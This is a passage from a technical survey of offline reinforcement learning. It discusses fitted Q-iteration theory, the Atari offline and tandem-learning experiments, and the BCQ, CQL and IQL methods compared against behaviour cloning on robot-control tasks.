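*Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* weights the recorded data using estimated weights. Its error bound multiplies the error in the weights by either the violation of Bellman completeness or a multiple of the distance between the true Q-function and the function class, whichever is smaller. Accurate weights can therefore make up for missing completeness. But the weights discount most of the added random records, so the estimate gains little from those records.

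Policy search is harder because the right weights depend on the unknown optimal policy. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* smooths FQI using a temperature that controls how random the resulting policy is. With suitable weights, the errors shrink each round once the estimate is close to the smoothed optimum. Gradually changing the temperature extends this result to any starting point.

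### Faster rates

The standard bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the dataset size, so reducing the bound to a tenth takes 100 times the data. Two results from 2024 give conditions under which ten times the data is enough.

Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed only how the regression measures its errors. They work with costs instead of rewards and scale them so that all values and targets lie between 0 and 1. For a prediction $y$ and a target $\tilde y$, they replace the squared error with the log-loss

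$$\tilde y\log\frac1y+(1-\tilde y)\log\frac1{1-y}.$$

Squared error and log-loss both have their minimum at the mean of the targets, but they weight errors differently. Near a mean of $m$, the curvature of the log-loss is $1/(m(1-m))$, about 25 times as large at 0.01 as at 0.5. The extra weight near zero is useful because a nonnegative outcome with a mean near zero cannot vary much, which makes those records more reliable. Squared error weights all records as if they were equally noisy.

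With log-loss, the suboptimality is at most about

$$\frac{\gamma^k+\sqrt{C\,\bar v^*/n}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{C}{n\,(1-\gamma)^4},$$

where $\bar v^*$ is the expected cost of the optimal policy, and logarithmic factors are left out. If the optimal policy always reaches its goal at no cost, the square root disappears and, with enough rounds, the loss falls as $1/n$. The result still assumes completeness and coverage of all policies.

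Ayoub and colleagues tested this on a version of Mountain Car with a penalty of 1 if the car has not reached the top after 800 steps and no penalty otherwise. The logs contained up to 30,000 trajectories of uniformly random actions, of which 1, 5 or 30 reached the top. With log-loss, FQI learned a nearly optimal policy even from logs with a single success. With squared error, FQI needed more data and improved as the number of successes rose. FQI with log-loss could therefore learn well from a very poor behaviour policy here, although the penalty depended only on whether the car arrived within the limit, not on how quickly. On Atari games, log-loss helped in Seaquest but made little difference in Asterix.

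Duan and Wainwright (2024), in *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning*, derive the $1/n$ rate from the stability of the task. They call a task stable if a small change in the policy causes only a proportionally small change in what happens later. For example, a slightly different push on the accelerator leads to a slightly different path.

The Bellman residual is the amount by which the estimate violates the Bellman equation. Their proof averages it over the optimal policy's visits and over the learned policy's visits, and the difference between these averages bounds the learned policy's suboptimality. Standard proofs drop one of the averages and get a loss bound proportional to the residual $\varepsilon$. In a stable problem, the two policies visit nearly the same states, so the averages mostly cancel and the loss is at most proportional to $H^3\varepsilon^2$, where $H$ is the horizon.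 Similarly, in the smaller hedging example, missing the best hedge by a small amount led to a loss of only the square of that amount.

In a Mountain Car task with continuous force, Duan and Wainwright ran FQI on datasets of about 36,000 to 442,000 samples, with 80 trials at each sample size $n$. Over the larger datasets, the loss fell in proportion to $n^{-1}$, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent from −1.08 to −0.91. The usual theory predicts an exponent of −0.5.

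The 20-step chain is not stable in this sense, because a single wrong action ends the episode. Duan and Wainwright also assume a form of completeness, and their theorem applies only once the estimate is close to $Q^*$. Pessimism may help the estimate get that close, but they find it unnecessary afterwards. If the mix of records makes FQI diverge, the estimate never gets close enough for the faster rate to apply.

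## Atari agents trained on another agent's record

Theory offers few guarantees for deep Q-learning, which trains a whole neural network rather than just a linear function of fixed features. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, many of them on Atari 2600 video games. Two well-known Atari studies seem to contradict each other. In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) trained agents only on the record of another agent's play, and many of them outscored that agent. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) gave two identical learners the same data but let only one of them choose the actions, and the other usually failed to learn the game properly.

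The two results conflict less than they appear to. The records differed in how many policies they mixed at once, and the 2020 comparison favoured the offline agents for reasons unrelated to the data.

### Fifty million decisions per run

Agarwal and colleagues trained DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent, on 60 games, five times per game, and saved every transition. Each run covers 200 million video frames, and the agent repeats each chosen action for four frames, so a run contains about 50 million transitions. All 300 runs together contain about 15 billion. The play recorded in each run begins nearly random and ends with that of a trained agent, so the behaviour policy is a long series of policies.

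The games were also partly random. According to the *DQN Replay Dataset* page, the game ignored the agent's new action 25% of the time and repeated the previous one ("sticky actions"). As in "Left or Right", this is noise in the transitions, not an error in the record.

Agarwal and colleagues then trained new networks on these records without any further play, using five times as many updates as the original agent. They compared several versions of Q-learning:

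- QR-DQN predicts the spread of possible future rewards as well as their mean.
- Ensemble-DQN trains several value estimates side by side and averages them to choose an action. A variant also uses the average in the training targets.
- Random Ensemble Mixture (REM), the paper's own method, mixes several estimates with new random weights at every update and requires the mixture to satisfy the Bellman equation.

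The table shows how they did on a scale where random play scores 0 and the fully trained online DQN scores 100.

| Offline method | Median score over 60 games | Games in which it beat online DQN |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, original settings | 83.4 | 17 |
| DQN with the Adam optimiser | 111.9 | 41 |
| Ensemble-DQN | 111.0 | 39 |
| Ensemble-DQN with averaged targets | 112.1 | 43 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9 | 45 |
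| REM | 123.8 | 49 |

The top row is the only like-for-like comparison. In most games, offline DQN with the original settings scored lower than the agent that had produced its data. Switching to Adam, a different rule for turning errors into network updates, raised the number of games in which offline DQN scored higher from 17 to 41, but the online agent had not used Adam. When Ostrovski and colleagues later used Adam for both of their learners, both improved and the gap stayed about the same. Much of the apparent advantage of offline learning in the table therefore comes from comparing a better algorithm with an older one.

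The result still matters because an offline agent can't correct its mistakes by playing, and even the simplest method stayed far from collapse, with a median of 83.

### Smaller and poorer records

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much recorded data QR-DQN and REM need by training them on random samples of 1% to 100% of the trajectories in five games. With 10% of the data, or about 5 million transitions, both methods roughly matched the fully trained online DQN. With 1%, their scores dropped sharply.

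A random sample keeps the same mixture of early and late policies, so this experiment changed the size of the record but barely changed its variety. Another experiment used only the first 20 million frames of each run, which is also about 5 million transitions, but all from the period when the agent still played badly. The offline agents usually outscored the best policy that DQN had found by then. This agrees with the small examples in earlier sections.

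These scores come from the best checkpoint of each training run. According to the paper, agents could get worse if training went on too long. Someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't choose checkpoints this way, because comparing them requires playing the game.

### Two learners and one player

Ostrovski and colleagues based their design on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Two young animals received the same visual input, but only the one that controlled the movement producing it developed adequate vision.

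In the "tandem" version for Q-learning, an active agent plays and stores its transitions in a replay buffer, which holds the most recent million. The active agent and a passive agent train on the same batches from this buffer, in the same order. They have the same network architecture and learning rule, and differ only in their random starting weights. The passive agent plays only in separate test games, which aren't used for training.

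Both agents used Double DQN, a version of deep Q-learning that picks the next action with one network and evaluates it with another to reduce overestimation. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one. The same gap appeared in smaller games, in simple control tasks and with a more advanced Atari agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents' highest-valued actions differed in more than 75% of recorded states on average, although the agents assigned similar values to the actions the active agent usually took.

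The active agent's success shows that the data were good enough for this kind of learner if it collected them itself. When the active agent overrates an action, it soon takes that action, and the disappointing result enters the buffer. The passive agent's errors can persist because the active agent has no reason to try an action that only the passive agent overrates.

A second design, the "forked tandem", removes the difference in starting weights. One agent trains normally for a while. The experimenters then copy its network and stop training the original, but let it keep playing with its policy fixed. The copy trains on the resulting data, which is unlimited and comes from the same good policy the copy started with.

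Its performance nevertheless fell quickly in all but the easiest games, so collecting more data from a good policy did not preserve that policy, let alone improve on it.

### More random actions helped

Ostrovski and colleagues ran most of their detailed tests on four games: Breakout, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. One test varied the exploration rate, the probability that the active agent takes a random action instead of the one with the highest estimated value. Raising this rate substantially increased the passive agent's score as a fraction of the active agent's.

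A ratio can also rise because the active agent gets worse, and random actions hurt its play in games that need precise control. The forked design is a cleaner test because the experimenters changed the exploration rate only after they had stopped training the active agent, so every passive agent started from the same network and learned from the same underlying policy. Higher exploration rates again helped the passive agent keep its performance, so in these experiments action noise made the record more useful even though each random action made the recorded play slightly worse.

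Sticky actions, unlike random choices by the agent, had no substantial effect on the gap. The difference makes sense because a random choice puts a different action into the log, together with its consequences. When the game repeats an old action, the log still contains the action the agent intended. The outcomes become more variable, but the learner gets no more examples of the actions the agent avoids.

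The passive agent also did better with a larger replay buffer, which let it use older transitions while the active agent still used only the latest million. However, the larger buffers mostly delayed the passive agent's decline rather than preventing it. A comparable test in small control tasks gave similar results.

The most effective change was to train the passive agent partly on data from its own play. The gap shrank substantially when this data made up 10% to 20% of the total, and it disappeared at 50%. The passive agent's own data include the actions whose values it currently overestimates, so a modest amount can correct errors that a much larger amount of another agent's data leaves uncorrected.

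### Bootstrapping made the errors larger but did not start them

Bootstrapping, the use of a learner's own value estimates in its training targets, was an obvious suspect because it spreads errors from state to state. Ostrovski and colleagues tested it by replacing parts of the passive agent's target,

$$r+\gamma\,\bar Q_P\!\left(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_P(s',a')\right),$$

with the active agent's estimates. Here $Q_P$ is the passive agent's network and $\bar Q_P$ its target network. They replaced the network that selects the next action, the one that evaluates it, or both.

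With both replaced, the two agents trained on the same states, actions and targets. The passive agent no longer overestimated values, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. With its own targets, it had strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of the 57 games, and the errors had grown during training. Bootstrapping from its own estimates therefore amplifies the passive agent's errors, but most of the gap in scores between the two agents remains without it.

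In a stricter test using the forked design, the copied network was trained only to estimate the values of the policy producing the data, rather than to find a better policy. One version used SARSA, whose target contains the value of the next recorded action instead of the maximum. Another used supervised regression on the total reward that followed each recorded action, which involves neither bootstrapping nor a maximum.

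The regression's error on the recorded data became small. But when the network played by choosing the actions with the highest estimates, its play collapsed as badly as before. A fresh network trained with the same regression never played better than chance.

A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how an agent can play terribly even when its errors on the recorded data are small. Suppose there are 18 possible actions, and the recorded policy chooses at random in 1% of steps. The 17 actions it doesn't prefer then make up only 0.94% of the record. Suppose also that the preferred action is worth 10 in every state and the network estimates this value perfectly. The other actions are each worth 9.5, and the network's estimates for them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

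The root-mean-square error on the record is then only about 0.05. Yet in 95% of states, at least one of the 17 alternatives looks better than the preferred action. If the errors shrank like ordinary sampling errors, a policy with 10% random choices would supply ten times as many examples of the alternatives and reduce that figure to about 1.3%. (A neural network's errors need not shrink this neatly.)

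The figure also depends on the number of actions. With only three actions, as in Pong, and the original errors, it is 29%. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that in much of Pong a wrong move does no lasting harm, which may explain why Pong was an exception in several tests.

### What the network contributes

Training a neural network on one action also changes its estimates for other actions, which doesn't happen with a table. If those actions rarely appear in the data, nothing keeps their estimates accurate. This problem doesn't require bootstrapping, unlike the linear error growth in the previous section.

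The passive network had the same architecture as the active one, so it was large enough to represent a good policy. In one test, it learned to copy the active network's value estimates for all actions in each recorded state, including those the active agent did not take. This greatly reduced the performance gap between the two and closed it in some games. The same states were therefore much more useful when the learner also received information about the actions not taken.

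The passive agent did worse with more training on the same data, so its problem was not that it learned too slowly. It did better when it shared the first few of the active network's five layers and trained only the rest on its own. Its performance improved as it shared more layers, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final linear layer. In small control tasks, the gap between the two agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones, according to the main text, although a sentence in the appendix reverses both relationships.

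Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that the main cause is scarce data on actions the active agent doesn't prefer, combined with a network that extrapolates wrongly to those actions. They also conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless something else restrains it. This conjecture goes well beyond four heavily studied games, and the offline scores of Agarwal and colleagues are the most obvious evidence against its strongest form.

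### Why the two studies may both be right

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to dataset size. The tandem agents sampled from a buffer of one million transitions, about 2% of a run in the DQN replay record. But size can't be the whole explanation. New transitions keep replacing old ones in the buffer, so by the end of training the passive agent has also had access to a long history of play, though never all at once.

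Having the full record at once matters because an earlier policy may have preferred an action that the final policy rejects. The record then contains many examples of that action and of what replaced it, while a buffer of recent play has lost most of the earlier examples. Mixing old and new policies can therefore provide some of the variety that random actions would, without requiring any single policy to behave very randomly.

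The forked experiments give some direct evidence for this. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the copy either on new data from a fixed policy or on a frozen buffer of one million transitions from just before the fork, when the policy was still changing. The copy trained on the frozen buffer declined more slowly, even though the other kept receiving new data. They then tried to combine data from a changing policy with a continuous supply of new data by letting the active agent learn for one million steps, resetting it, and repeating this many times. The copy did better than with a fixed policy but not clearly better than with the frozen buffer.

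The choice of algorithm may explain more of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues got their best scores from QR-DQN and REM, while the tandem tests mostly used Double DQN. When Ostrovski and colleagues tried QR-DQN as the passive learner, it did significantly better in some games but worse in others. The studies also reported scores differently. If a larger record only delays the decline, as the larger buffers did, a score from the best checkpoint hides most of that decline.

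Neither study varied the number of transitions and the number of recorded policies independently, with the same learner, up to the full 50 million transitions. It is therefore unclear how much variety a large record needs, or how many random actions from a single policy could replace that variety. The studies also didn't measure how far their agents were from optimal play, and an offline agent that outscores DQN may still be far from it.

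### Offline Atari results since then

These experiments are five or six years old, and most later work on offline Q-learning in Atari limits the estimated values of rarely recorded actions in some way. The survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes a system that trained a single policy on 40 games, using networks of up to 80 million parameters. The system exceeded human-level scores, and its advantage over supervised methods was largest on records of mediocre play.

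Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Offline Model-Based RL via Jointly-Optimized World-Action Model Pretraining*, trained one network on 10 million transitions from each of 15 games in the DQN replay record. They trained it to predict the next screen as well as action values, and found that this stabilised Q-learning in large models. Their largest version reached 78.9% of human-level performance by interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores. *MHWA* (2026) reports 88.4% on 14 games with a network half that size. A smaller version of the earlier system, trained on the same data, scored 52.9%.

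Both systems penalise high values for actions outside the data. Their results show that Q-learning with this penalty can learn good policies from a fraction of the DQN replay record, but they don't show how well it would do without one.

Results are less favourable with much smaller records from a single policy. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) collected 100,000 transitions per Atari game from trained policies, 500 times fewer than in one DQN replay run. They tuned five methods extensively on each game. The table shows each method's interquartile mean score over 52 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the average recorded score.

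| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on the better episodes only | 0.986 |
| Behaviour cloning on all episodes | 0.953 |
| Conservative Q-learning, which penalises the values of unrecorded actions | 0.911 |
| Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a desired total reward | 0.840 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which excludes actions that look rare in the data | 0.052 |

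The top three differ by less than the margin of error, so Q-learning had no visible advantage over imitation. Omi and colleagues did not test plain DQN, but BCQ may come close to it here. With the thresholds they tried, BCQ could choose any action estimated to be at least 1% to 10% as likely as the most common one, which excludes very little. If that is why it failed, the result fits the tandem experiments, since the records in this study contained little data and little variety.

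*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent repeat of the tandem experiments, but it uses a different kind of learner. DreamerV3 learns a model of the environment and trains its policy inside that model. The paper compares three kinds of agent on 31 robot-control, manipulation and simplified Atari tasks. An active agent collected its own data, a tandem agent received the same batches in the same order, and a passive agent had access to the active agent's complete record from the start.

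Both offline agents did worse than the active one, and the tandem agent did especially badly. This somewhat supports the idea that access to the whole record helps, although the passive agent was often unstable too. In some tasks, including a simplified Space Invaders, the passive agent learned faster than the active agent with no loss in performance. When Chen and colleagues gave the offline agents the active agent's model of the environment, the gap remained, though its size varied by task. As with the shared targets in Atari, removing one source of error did not close the gap.

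Chen and colleagues also trained passive agents on only the second half of the active agent's record, where its play was best. These agents did even worse than those trained on the full record, because the better data covered fewer states. Adding 10% self-generated data restored performance to the active agent's level. An adaptive schedule, which collected new data only when the model's errors in test play became unusually large, needed 5.7% on average.

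Data from deliberate exploration also helped. The 2025 survey describes a similar result for methods without a model of the environment, in which ordinary off-policy algorithms outperformed specialised offline ones on data collected purely to explore. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, pure exploration worked much less well on difficult tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run, because much of the data had little to do with the task. Agents did better at running when the data collector was rewarded for both exploring and running.

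## Robot-control simulations with noisy demonstrations

An Atari agent chooses among at most 18 actions, but a simulated robot chooses how hard to turn each of its joints, so a log can contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, showed that ordinary off-policy learning performs badly on such logs. For one of their logs, they deliberately added noise to an expert's actions, much as Halperin did with the option hedges.

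### Four datasets

The robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, have to run or hop forwards in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The learner is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which adapts deep Q-learning to continuous actions. Searching every possible action for the highest value would take too long, so DDPG trains two networks. The critic estimates the Q-function from the targets $r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$, and the actor $\pi$ learns to output actions that the critic rates highly. The actor replaces the $\max$ in FQI and is just as prone to settling on actions whose values are overestimated.

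Fujimoto and colleagues used DDPG agents to produce four kinds of log. Joint commands range from −1 to 1.

- **Final buffer:** one million transitions from a whole training run, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the actions.
- **Concurrent:** one million transitions with noise of 0.1, on which a second agent trains at the same time as the agent that is acting.
- **Imitation:** one million transitions from a trained expert.
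- **Imperfect demonstrations:** 100,000 transitions from an expert that acts at random 30% of the time and has noise of 0.3 added to its other actions.

On each of the first three logs, a new DDPG agent did much worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. This performance gap appeared in every trial of the concurrent test, an early version of the tandem experiment in Atari. When trained only on expert data, the new agent soon began choosing actions that the expert never took and whose values it overestimated.

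A small example from the same paper shows how this can happen even when every recorded value is correct. In state A, action 1 earns a reward of 1 and leads to state B. In state B, action 0 leads back to A. No other move earns a reward, and the log contains only these two optimal moves. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value from similar states where the log records that action. Each action is recorded in only one state, so the method uses its value there for both states. With $\gamma=0.9$, it values action 1 at 5.3 and action 0 at 4.7. Both values are correct for the recorded state-action pairs, but the resulting policy also picks action 1 in state B, where it earns nothing.

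The heavy noise in the final buffer did not prevent the failure. In Atari, more random actions helped a passive learner, but there were few possible actions to cover. HalfCheetah has six joints, and dividing each joint's range into ten parts gives a million combinations. A million random actions would supply about one record per combination, spread over all the states the robot visits. In two much smaller tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, DDPG learned from 5,000 completely random steps.

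### Why cloning failed on the imperfect demonstrations

Fujimoto and colleagues report the results for the imperfect demonstrations as graphs. DDPG, two forms of behaviour cloning, and a version of deep Q-learning with discretised actions all did poorly. Their method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator.

Averaging the recorded actions recovered the right one in the hedging example, but cloning fails here because the noise is different. A clone trained with squared error learns the average recorded action for each state. The Gaussian noise averages out, except where actions are cut off at the limits of the range, but the random actions shift the average. If they are centred on zero and make up 30% of the log, the average is $0.7a^*$, where $a^*$ is the expert's action. An expert command of 0.8 becomes 0.56, however large the log is. (This calculation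 is not in the paper.) A clone that reproduced the whole spread of recorded actions would avoid the shrinkage, but it would act at random part of the time.

Rewards can help distinguish random actions from intended ones, since random actions tend to lead to worse results. A learning method has to use the rewards without relying on the critic's value estimates for actions that aren't in the data. BCQ and two later methods do this in different ways.

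### Staying near recorded actions: BCQ

BCQ trains a generator to propose actions similar to those in the log, and the critic chooses only among these proposals. The generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. One compresses an action into a few random numbers $z$, and the other reconstructs the action from $z$ and the state.

1. Train the generator by minimising $\sum(a-\tilde a)^2$, where $\tilde a$ is the reconstruction of the recorded action $a$. A second term keeps the distribution of $z$ close to a standard normal, so that new actions can come from random draws.
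2. For each next state $s'$, generate ten candidate actions $a_i$. A perturbation network may shift each by at most $\Phi$.
3. Compute the target from two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_i\left[0.75\min_{j}Q_j(s',a_i)+0.25\max_{j}Q_j(s',a_i)\right].$$

4. Train both critics by minimising $\sum(y-Q_j(s,a))^2$, and train the perturbation network to raise $Q_1$.

BCQ gives extra weight to the lower of its two critics' value estimates. This makes it mildly pessimistic where data are scarce, because the estimates tend to differ most there. To choose an action, it generates ten candidates, perturbs them and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

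BCQ amounts to behavioural cloning with a single candidate and $\Phi=0$, and becomes ordinary Q-learning with unlimited candidates and a large $\Phi$. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased $\Phi$ on expert data, performance dropped and the values became less stable. They also proved that a tabular version does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state, provided that transitions are deterministic and the log consists of whole trajectories. If transitions are random, one lucky outcome in the log can still make a bad action look good.

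BCQ suits the imperfect demonstrations because 70% of the logged actions are close to the expert's. If the generator reproduces the recorded frequencies, the chance that all ten candidates come from the random part is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million. When good actions are rarer, the candidates often don't include one. An action that makes up 10% of the log for a state is among ten candidates 65% of the time, and one that makes up 1% only about 10% of the time. Generating more candidates would help, but it would also produce more odd actions with overestimated values.

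### Lowering the values of unrecorded actions: CQL

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves the choice of actions open and changes the critic instead. *Counterfactual Conservative Q Learning for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes its loss as

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right],$$

averaged over the states in the log. Here $\beta$ is the distribution of recorded actions, $\mu$ is usually the current policy, and $y$ is the ordinary target. The squared error is the regression from FQI. The other part pushes down the values of actions the current policy would take and pushes up the values of recorded ones. If the policy takes each action as often as the log does, the two pushes cancel. CQL alternates between fitting this critic and improving the policy against it.

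In a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the exact effect:

$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right).$$

Conservative Q-learning lowers a policy's estimated value by $0.11\alpha$ if the policy always takes an action that makes up 90% of the log, by $9\alpha$ if the action makes up 10%, and by $99\alpha$ if it makes up 1%. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, proves that under mild conditions the policy's estimated value stays below its true value.

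In a problem with one decision, a good action that makes up 10% of the log has to be better than the common one by about $8.9\alpha$ before CQL prefers a policy that always takes it. A larger log does not lower this threshold, because CQL's penalty stays the same unless the user lowers $\alpha$, whereas a penalty based on counts shrinks as records accumulate. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Tutorial, Review, and Perspectives on Open Problems*, note that CQL tends to underestimate values too much. In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), CQL's performance on Walker2d and HalfCheetah fell as random samples replaced expert ones in the log.

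### Learning only from recorded actions: IQL

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine published in 2022, never asks the critic about an unrecorded action during training. It adds a network $V(s)$ that estimates how good the better recorded actions in a state are, and fits it with a lopsided squared error:

$$L_V=\mathbb{E}\left[w\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))^2\right],\qquad w=\begin{cases}\tau & \text{if } Q(s,a)>V(s)\\ 1-\tau & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

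With $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, it approaches the value of the best one. The critic then uses $V$ in place of the $\max$:

$$L_Q=\mathbb{E}\left[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\right].$$

Finally, the policy learns to imitate the logged actions, with more weight on the better ones, a form of advantage filtering. Its loss is $-\mathbb{E}[e^{h(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, where $h$ sets how strongly the weights depend on the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$.

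IQL's weakness shows up in the example with two buttons from the first section, where "left" earns 3 and the recorded button presses after "right" earn 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. With $\tau=0.7$, $V$ after "right" comes out at

$$10\cdot\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9}\approx 2.1,$$

so IQL prefers "left", even with unlimited data. With $\tau=0.9$, the value is 5 and IQL prefers "right", as FQI does. A higher $\tau$ therefore helps when good actions are rare, but it also makes $V$ more sensitive to recorded actions whose values the critic happens to overestimate.

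### Noise and complexity when the optimum is known

The robot simulators have no known optimal policy, so Fujimoto and colleagues could compare learners only with the demonstrator. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026), in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, built artificial control tasks whose optimal policy is known. They generate a random neural network that defines the optimal action for every state, and they reward the agent for coming close to that action. The number of layers in the network sets the complexity of the optimal policy.

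Their offline experiment uses 8 state variables and 4 action variables between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy mixes the optimal action $a^*$ with the action $\tilde a$ of a second random network:

$$a=(1-u)\,a^*+u\,\tilde a,$$

where $u$ is a fresh uniform draw between 0 and the maximum noise level at every step. For each combination of noise and complexity, Pleiss and colleagues collected 50,000 transitions and trained a clone and IQL with $\tau=0.7$. The score is 1 minus the mean absolute error of the actions. Always choosing 0.5 already scores about 0.75, so the useful part of the scale is short. Each cell of the table gives the scores of the behaviour policy, the clone and IQL, in that order.

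| Maximum noise | Complexity 1 | Complexity 10 | Complexity 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 / 0.998 / 0.997 | 1.000 / 0.979 / 0.979 | 1.000 / 0.803 / 0.798 |
| 0.1 | 0.982 / 0.981 / 0.981 | 0.979 / 0.971 / 0.970 | 0.983 / 0.801 / 0.799 |
| 0.25 | 0.957 / 0.956 / 0.958 | 0.960 / 0.955 / 0.956 | 0.958 / 0.797 / 0.792 |
| 0.5 | 0.901 / 0.902 / 0.938 | 0.916 / 0.913 / 0.937 | 0.918 / 0.789 / 0.791 |
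| 1.0 | 0.836 / 0.840 / 0.912 | 0.817 / 0.818 / 0.900 | 0.840 / 0.770 / 0.780 |

Up to a noise level of 0.25, IQL does no better than the clone, so using the rewards has no visible benefit. At 0.5 and 1.0, the clone still matches the behaviour policy, but IQL beats both at the two lower complexities. At the highest noise level, IQL closes a little under half of the gap to the optimum.

The clone's scores are what this kind of noise should produce. The second network always shifts the action in a given state the same way, so averaging can't remove its influence. At a noise level of 1.0, the average recorded action lies halfway between $a^*$ and $\tilde a$. Two independent uniform numbers differ by 1/3 on average, so a clone that reproduced the average recorded action exactly would be off by about 1/6 and score 0.83.

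At complexity 50, both learners' scores collapse at every noise level. Cloning scores only 0.803 even without noise, when every record contains the exact optimal action and cloning is ordinary regression with perfect labels. Neither noise nor value learning can be responsible for that score. The networks failed to learn such a complicated function from this log. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that 50,000 transitions were too few, but they didn't try a larger dataset, a larger network or longer training.

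They also read IQL's success as evidence that it pieces together good trajectories from bad ones. The task barely tests this, because the reward at each step depends only on how close the current action is to the optimal one, and the transitions keep states evenly spread whatever the agent does. Picking the action with the highest immediate reward is therefore optimal. As in option hedging, a bad action doesn't leave the agent in a worse state, whereas it does for a robot that is about to fall over.

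### When value learning beats cloning

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches on tasks with many steps. Their theory covers finite problems in which no trajectory earns more than 1 in total, as when a robot either succeeds or fails. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their bounds on the suboptimality are

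$$\text{cloning: }\;\frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{SH}{N},\qquad \text{pessimistic value learning: }\;\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{N}}+\frac{C^*SH}{N}.$$

Here $S$ is the number of states, $N$ the number of transitions, $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, and $C^*$ the concentrability coefficient for the optimal policy. The first cloning term does not shrink with more data. With 100 states, a horizon of 100 and a million transitions, the bounds are 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for value learning if the log comes from the optimal policy ($C^*=1$). At $C^*=1.01$, the cloning bound rises to 0.51, while the value-learning bound stays at 0.11. These are upper bounds rather than measured results, but they suggest that cloning's advantage depends on almost perfect data.

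Kumar and colleagues also proved that, for $C^*=1$, no method can improve on cloning's rate in the worst case. Value learning can still outperform cloning on expert data if the choice of action matters much in only a few states, called critical states. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but at a narrow doorway it has to steer precisely. Value learning can use the rewards to learn that most actions in the open room are good enough, while cloning trains the robot to copy the expert's exact path everywhere.

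For noisy experts, if the log gives enough weight to everything the optimal policy does regularly, the bound for value learning grows with $\sqrt H$, while the bound for cloning an equal amount of clean expert data grows with $H$. Noisy data can include mistakes, their consequences, and recoveries, which are absent from a log of flawless runs.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with CQL and a simulated robot arm that has to open drawers and grasp objects. The noisy logs contain failed attempts by a scripted expert with added noise. All logs for a task are the same size, and the table gives success rates.

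| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open-grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| close-open-grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| pick-place-open-grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Most of the gain came from the noisy data, as we can see by comparing the last two columns, which both use CQL. In the longest task, the success rate rose from 23.5% to 85.7%. Comparing the first column with the last would not separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm.

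Tuning also matters a great deal. The full comparison on expert data covers 11 tasks, including mazes and a robot hand. Untuned CQL beat cloning in one task, tied in another where both scored zero, and lost in nine. After tuning that used only the log, it won eight and lost two, although several of the differences are small. This helps explain why other studies disagree about which approach is better. It is also consistent with the results on small Atari logs from trained policies, where imitation did at least as well as CQL.

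The success with noisy experts is consistent with CQL's decline on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, where records from a random policy replaced some of the expert's. A noisy expert still spends its time in useful states and makes its mistakes there, while a random policy on a walking robot mostly produces records of falling over.

### Noise that helps a clone

A clone can also benefit from noise if the noise averages out. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) added zero-mean Gaussian noise to a scripted robot arm that puts a square nut on a peg, and trained clones on 200 or 50 episodes. The table shows how often the clones succeeded in tests with slight random disturbances to the arm's movement.

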